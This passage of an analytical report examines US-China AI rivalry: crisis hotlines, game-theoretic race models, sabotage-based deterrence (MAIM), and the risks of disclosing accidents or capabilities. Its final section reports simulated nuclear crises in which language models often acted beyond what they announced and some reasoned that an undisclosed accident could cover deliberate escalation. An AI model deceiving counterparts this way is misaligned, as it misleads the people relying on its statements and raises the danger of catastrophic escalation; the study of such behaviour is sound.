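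Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. He fears that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. American and Chinese officials have not yet agreed on what an AI incident is. This makes the planned channel different from the Cold War hotline, to which some journalists have compared it, because the two leaders on that line already knew what a nuclear attack was.

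### Reassurance and intelligence

Bessent says the talks are meant to prevent misunderstanding. Some Americans also value them for what they reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (quoted in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

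Chu no longer works for the government, so her remark is not evidence of what American negotiators intend. She was also arguing for dialogue, perhaps to listeners who thought it a favour to China. But if a former official can state this aim in public, Chinese officials will have considered it, and it gives them a reason to send people who know little. Bessent's call for more transparency could serve either purpose, as arms inspections can.

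American agencies have just accused Chinese companies of taking the output of American models, so they too will probably worry about what the other country's experts could learn from an exchange on testing. If a laboratory describes how it checks whether a model can break into networks, it also reveals what it thinks models can do, and a rival could use the same test to measure its own progress towards a weapon. Bessent hopes to exchange such methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, suggests starting with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive, but he warns that distrust could slow even this.

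China has an old argument for secrecy that may apply to AI. Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has explained that a country with a small nuclear force protects it partly by keeping others unsure of its size. A government behind in AI might reason the same way, since openness could show its rival exactly how far behind it is. Chinese officials have also compared crisis lines to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, arguing that the crews of American ships and aircraft would act more recklessly near China if they felt protected from the consequences. China might similarly fear that a reliable way to explain AI accidents would make American companies more willing to risk them.

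Other Chinese experts favour the channel because it requires little of either side. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need not trust each other first, only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. He wants them to name points of contact, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures, so that each can establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. In Washington, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for getting into the habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

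Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that it will do much to reduce competition, since companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. He also questions whether the two governments would use it effectively. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects harder subjects, such as distillation and the use of AI in weapons, to wait until there is more trust. Sun's proposals could come sooner, because a rival would learn nothing about any particular model from a list of telephone numbers and a shared scale of incidents.

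## What do the conditions imply for a rivalry over AI?

American and Chinese officials have named many of their fears about AI. Whether that makes the rivalry safer depends partly on why each country is racing. If each races only because it expects the other to, a believable admission of fear could slow both down. But if a lead would bring lasting dominance, a rival's caution is a chance to pull ahead. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, the first case is a game of fear and the second is a game of greed. Researchers disagree about which one fits AI.

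### Is the AI race a game of fear or of greed?

Suppose two governments each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. A government that builds superintelligence first without a disaster gets 100, and the other gets less. A disaster leaves both with nothing. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

| | Losing is ruinous, racing is fairly dangerous | Losing is ruinous, racing is very dangerous | Losing is bearable, two racers are far more dangerous than one |
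|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if one races | 15 per cent | 50 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Chance of disaster if both race | 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 50 per cent |
| What the loser gets if there is no disaster | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Value of racing alone | 85 | 50 | 85 |
| Value of holding back while the rival races | 17 | 10 | 51 |
| Value when both race | 42 | 24 | 40 |
| Best choice | Race whatever the rival does | Race only if the rival races | Race only if the rival holds back |

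When losing is ruinous and racing is only fairly dangerous, both governments race and get 42 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* frames the AI race. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China as speeding up even though both acknowledge that the result could be a global catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explains that each side fears the other getting there first more than it fears the known danger. Admitting this fear does not help, because each government would race even if it were sure that its rival had stopped.

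If racing is very dangerous even for a side that races alone, the game becomes one of fear. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models companies, finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Each must also be able to see whether the others have stopped. If they can't, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing while it waits for the others to give up. A government in this position gains from telling its rival that it would stop if the rival did, provided each can check what the other does.

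The game of greed arises when a government could tolerate losing the race, but if both sides raced, they would cut so many corners that the race itself would become the main danger. Each then hopes the other will back down. A government that announces it is slowing down out of caution makes racing safer and more rewarding for its rival.

With these payoffs, a government prefers mutual restraint once it thinks racing alone carries more than a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Evidence that the technology is dangerous may therefore calm a rival more than any statement about intentions, but only if both governments find it convincing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and lets the winner's advantage range from none to total. It argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*,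 an online essay, lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

Others question whether the lead is worth having. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if the market is large enough, companies can race even when they expect success to leave them worse off. So a race doesn't prove that companies think the prize is worth the danger.

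Leaders' statements do not settle which game they are in. Amodei's fear of slowing down while others continue fits a game of fear. But Trump is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to keep the American lead, which fits a government that would race no matter what China did.

### What happens when rivals know each other's progress?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a level of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.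 A team's enmity measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If there are two teams, enmity is 1 and the highest possible capability is 2, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know.

| What the teams know | Safety of the winner | Average chance of disaster | Chance if capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4 | Chance if capabilities are 1.8 and 0.2 |
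|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability only | Half its capability | 33 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Both capabilities | Its lead, up to 1 | 42 per cent | 80 per cent | 0 |

Disclosing both teams' capabilities removes the danger of a disaster when one team is far ahead and greatly increases it when the teams are close. If the capabilities are 1.4 and 1.6, the weaker team has no reason to keep its precautions, since losing the race is as bad as a disaster. Dropping them raises its score to 1.4, and the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

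Less hostile teams may be safer if they know more. If enmity is 0.5 and the highest capability is 1, revealing both teams' capabilities lowers the average chance of disaster from 56 to 42 per cent. Teams that know neither capability are still the safest, but a government cannot easily avoid knowing how good its own laboratories are.

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less by cutting safety, so public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, it becomes more dangerous once a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

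Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed it was behind, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers think the Americans might not have rushed if Moscow had backed its claims with proof. The Soviet Union did prove its abilities in space by launching Sputnik in October 1957, but its lead was small, and the United States sped up and launched a satellite four months later.

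South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and assembled its first bomb in 1979 without setting off an arms race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases show the model's logic is plausible, but they were chosen to fit it. And the two superpowers might have built missiles quickly whatever they had told each other.

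The size of the gap between rivals matters a great deal for AI. The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, cited in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025), think the United States and China are probably only months apart, and they doubt that either could gain a decisive advantage. If they are right on both points, publishing capabilities should do little harm. If the gap is that small but a decisive advantage is possible, the two countries are in the worst position for openness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people who fall behind respond much as the laggard does in these models.

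### Red lines backed by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on threats instead of restraint. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain complete dominance. They propose a system of deterrence based on this expectation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each government says which projects it would not tolerate and shows that it is ready to act against them. Its responses could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities.

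The clearest red line the plan suggests is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. The plan also requires governments to keep their data centres visible and to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals panic. A government that took part would therefore disclose its fear, its red line and a weak point that it would have to leave open.

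*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues that nobody could watch this line reliably. AI already helps researchers, and its contribution may grow smoothly until it does nearly everything, so a rival could approach the line in small steps. Even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

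Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They add that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan, and that inspections could support earlier lines with wider margins. But MIRI finds this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, yet the government making the threat needs inspections to know when to carry it out. That government could avoid the problem only by threatening something easier to find, perhaps outside AI.

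They also disagree about whether a line has to be precise. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone, and everybody would notice a national power cut. There is no such obvious sign when an AI project crosses a line, so one government could strike at what the other considers ordinary research.

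Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a further objection. A government that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, trying to build it costs 10, and sabotage would stop the project 80 per cent of the time. Trying is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, which is better than stopping. Sabotage alone would deter the government only if it worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

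MIRI doubts that sabotage would work so well. The Stuxnet computer worm, used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them.

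The threat is more effective if it includes other targets. If a failed attempt would also bring attacks that cause the government a loss of 50, trying is worth 20 − 40 − 10 = −30, so the government stops. But those attacks could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence will rest on threats of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

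Hendrycks and Khoja say that their plan could help even if a rival kept going, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But a frightened government might also refuse to stop because it expects others to cheat. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that attacks would be hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unimportant because sabotage can stop a project whoever carried it out, but an unattributed attack can still make a government retaliate against the wrong country.

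Countries may drift into threatening sabotage without agreeing to any plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this as a possible default, and argues that it would be stable only if each side could see and damage the other's projects well enough. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to see and harder to mistake for something else, as plutonium plants were, but a line there would delay many of AI's benefits.

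### A promise that nobody could enforce

Sabotage appeals to governments partly because they cannot trust a rival's promises about what it would do after winning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an American promise to use superintelligence only peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem, because if AI made one country stronger than all the others combined, no court, alliance or army could hold it to an earlier promise.

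Suppose B's security is worth 40 to it, and attacking A's AI project now would leave B with 30. If A's project succeeds, A might become too strong for anyone to resist. B would then keep its 40 if A honoured its promises and get nothing if A did not.

| Chance that A becomes irresistible | What B expects if it waits | When B waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 30 if A would break its promise, 40 if A would keep it | Always |
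| 50 per cent | 20 if A would break its promise, 40 if A would keep it | If it thinks A is at least 50 per cent likely to keep its promise |

An honest statement by A's leaders that they mean no harm does little to raise B's trust, partly because different people may govern A by the time it matters. A truthful report of A's capabilities could even cause B to attack. If B did not trust A, and the report raised B's estimate of the chance that A becomes irresistible from 25 to 50 per cent, B would attack rather than wait.

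Much therefore depends on whether an AI lead would be decisive. If it would, B needs something that will still bind A after A has won. One proposal is to build AI systems that would refuse to help their own government overpower other countries. B would have to check that A's system worked this way and that A could not later replace it, which is harder than checking a promise about missiles. Conditional disclosure between computer programs, as DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it, requires the same checks.

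### Who could exploit an accident report?

A laboratory that reports a dangerous AI capability also reveals that it has built a capable AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders repair the software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models what happens when defenders and a competitor hear the same warning.

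In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability can publish a warning, which lets defenders protect themselves, or stay silent. The warning contains no technical details, but the competitor still learns something about the laboratory's progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. The competitor then decides whether to speed up. Speeding up harms the competitor more when the hazard is real, but benefits it more when it is behind and still has a chance to catch up.

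In Ding's example, the competitor gains from speeding up only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the laboratory is advanced. Of the laboratories that find a hazard, 70 per cent are advanced. If every laboratory that found a hazard had to publish a warning, the competitor would always speed up. When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose. This lowers the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories to exactly 60 per cent, and the competitor speeds up after some warnings but not others.

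Ding then adds a confidential channel to defenders that the competitor cannot see.

| | Public warnings only | Public warnings and a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 18 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Other laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 28 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Chance that the competitor speeds up after a public warning | 61 per cent | 8 per cent |
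| Change in the risk of an accident | −0.02 percentage points | −0.16 percentage points |

The reductions are small compared with the starting risk of 3.6 per cent, partly because few projects find a hazard and most of those that do stay silent. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward is a safer world, because it would accept the burden of reporting only if doing so lowered the risk. But in the example, if the outside reward is large enough, the competitor speeds up after every warning and accidents become more likely than if nobody could report.

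Ding's confidential channel keeps the competitor from learning about the report, but the channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to create would send an alert straight to the rival. A Chinese official who learned that an American AI had escaped from a test could tell Chinese laboratories that the Americans were further ahead than they had thought. The alert might also give the rival a reason for sabotage, since supporters of MAIM consider loss of control a threat to every country.

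A short alert that leaves out how capable the AI is would reduce both dangers. Reports of near misses could go to an outside body that passes on lessons without naming the laboratory. If both governments trusted that body, the arrangement would be closer to Ding's.

### Who could exploit a capability figure?

Companies already publish test scores for models they sell, so a rival learns most from the scores of an unreleased model. Judging by the race models, disclosure is riskiest when the rival is close behind. The rival learns that it might win the race by being a little less cautious, and the leader, knowing this, has reason to cut its own precautions.

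A government that is far behind faces a different danger if it admits this. In the models, the admission lets the leader relax and take more care. A real leader could also use the information to tighten export controls where they hurt most or to make harder demands in other disputes. Proving that Chinese laboratories were years behind might therefore make American ones safer but weaken Beijing's position in negotiations.

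If the leader discloses a large lead, a rival may give up the race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues expect. But a rival that fears permanent domination may attack the project instead, as in the example of a promise that nobody could enforce. The disclosed lead also has to be believable, since a laboratory or government may exaggerate its progress, as Khrushchev did. A test that showed only whether a model was above an agreed level would reveal less than an exact score, though a close rival could still learn from the result that it was close.

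### Who could exploit a statement of what would provoke action?

Suppose the United States told China that it would sabotage any Chinese data centre in which AI systems did AI research without human supervision. A Chinese government that only wanted to avoid a war would benefit from knowing what Washington feared. An ambitious one could try to avoid triggering the threat by leaving a few people nominally in charge or dividing the work among several sites. It would also learn that Washington expected to be able to detect such research, which might lead it to search for American spies.

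The warning also gives China time to prepare, as a threat would have given Iraq before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Suppose American sabotage would succeed 80 per cent of the time without a warning but 40 per cent after one, because China would have strengthened its defences. If a warning persuades China to stop with probability *r*, and the United States attempts sabotage otherwise, the chance of ending the project is *r* + 0.4(1 − *r*). This is higher than 80 per cent only if *r* is above two-thirds. If the United States thought *r* was lower, it might prefer to stay silent, unless it cared enough about avoiding a clash to accept a lower chance of stopping the project.

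A general statement such as "we would regard an attempt to dominate the world through AI as a threat to our survival" reveals less than a specific one, but an honest rival could more easily cross the line by accident. Governments could clarify the statement in private talks, though a rival would learn from each answer what it could get away with.

### Simulated crises between language models

Experiments with AI systems are another way to study how rivals use each other's statements. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

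Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and separately chose what it actually did. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident.

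Actions matched announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but went further than it had said in 70 per cent of its middle-level moves. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time, and opponents more often judged it unreliable.

GPT-5.2 illustrates the danger of believable restraint. In games without a deadline, it usually said it would hold back and then did, its opponents pressed ahead, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, after 18 mostly restrained turns, it launched a wide nuclear attack that the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces.

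The models were also not very open about accidents. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and in several of these a model reasoned that it could use its opponent's ignorance of the accident as cover for a deliberate escalation. A rival that has seen such behaviour would have reason to doubt even a true explanation later.

Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear move, the opponent stepped back only 25 per cent of the time. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible but played all 40 turns. How being believed affected the danger of a crisis depended on whether the opponent believed a threat to escalate or a promise to hold back.

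These results are weak evidence about governments. The rules gave every game a winner, so two leaders who kept the peace could not both succeed, and some of the models' apparent greed came from that rule. The models also received leader profiles, including one of an unpredictable leader. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so something other than the deadline may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. No model made even a small concession, whereas Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

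Payne accepts that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing of language models to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The findings bear more directly on governments that ask such models for advice. A model that seems cautious in an open-ended exercise may recommend a nuclear strike when a deadline approaches, so officials would need to test it with and without a deadline before relying on its advice about a rival.
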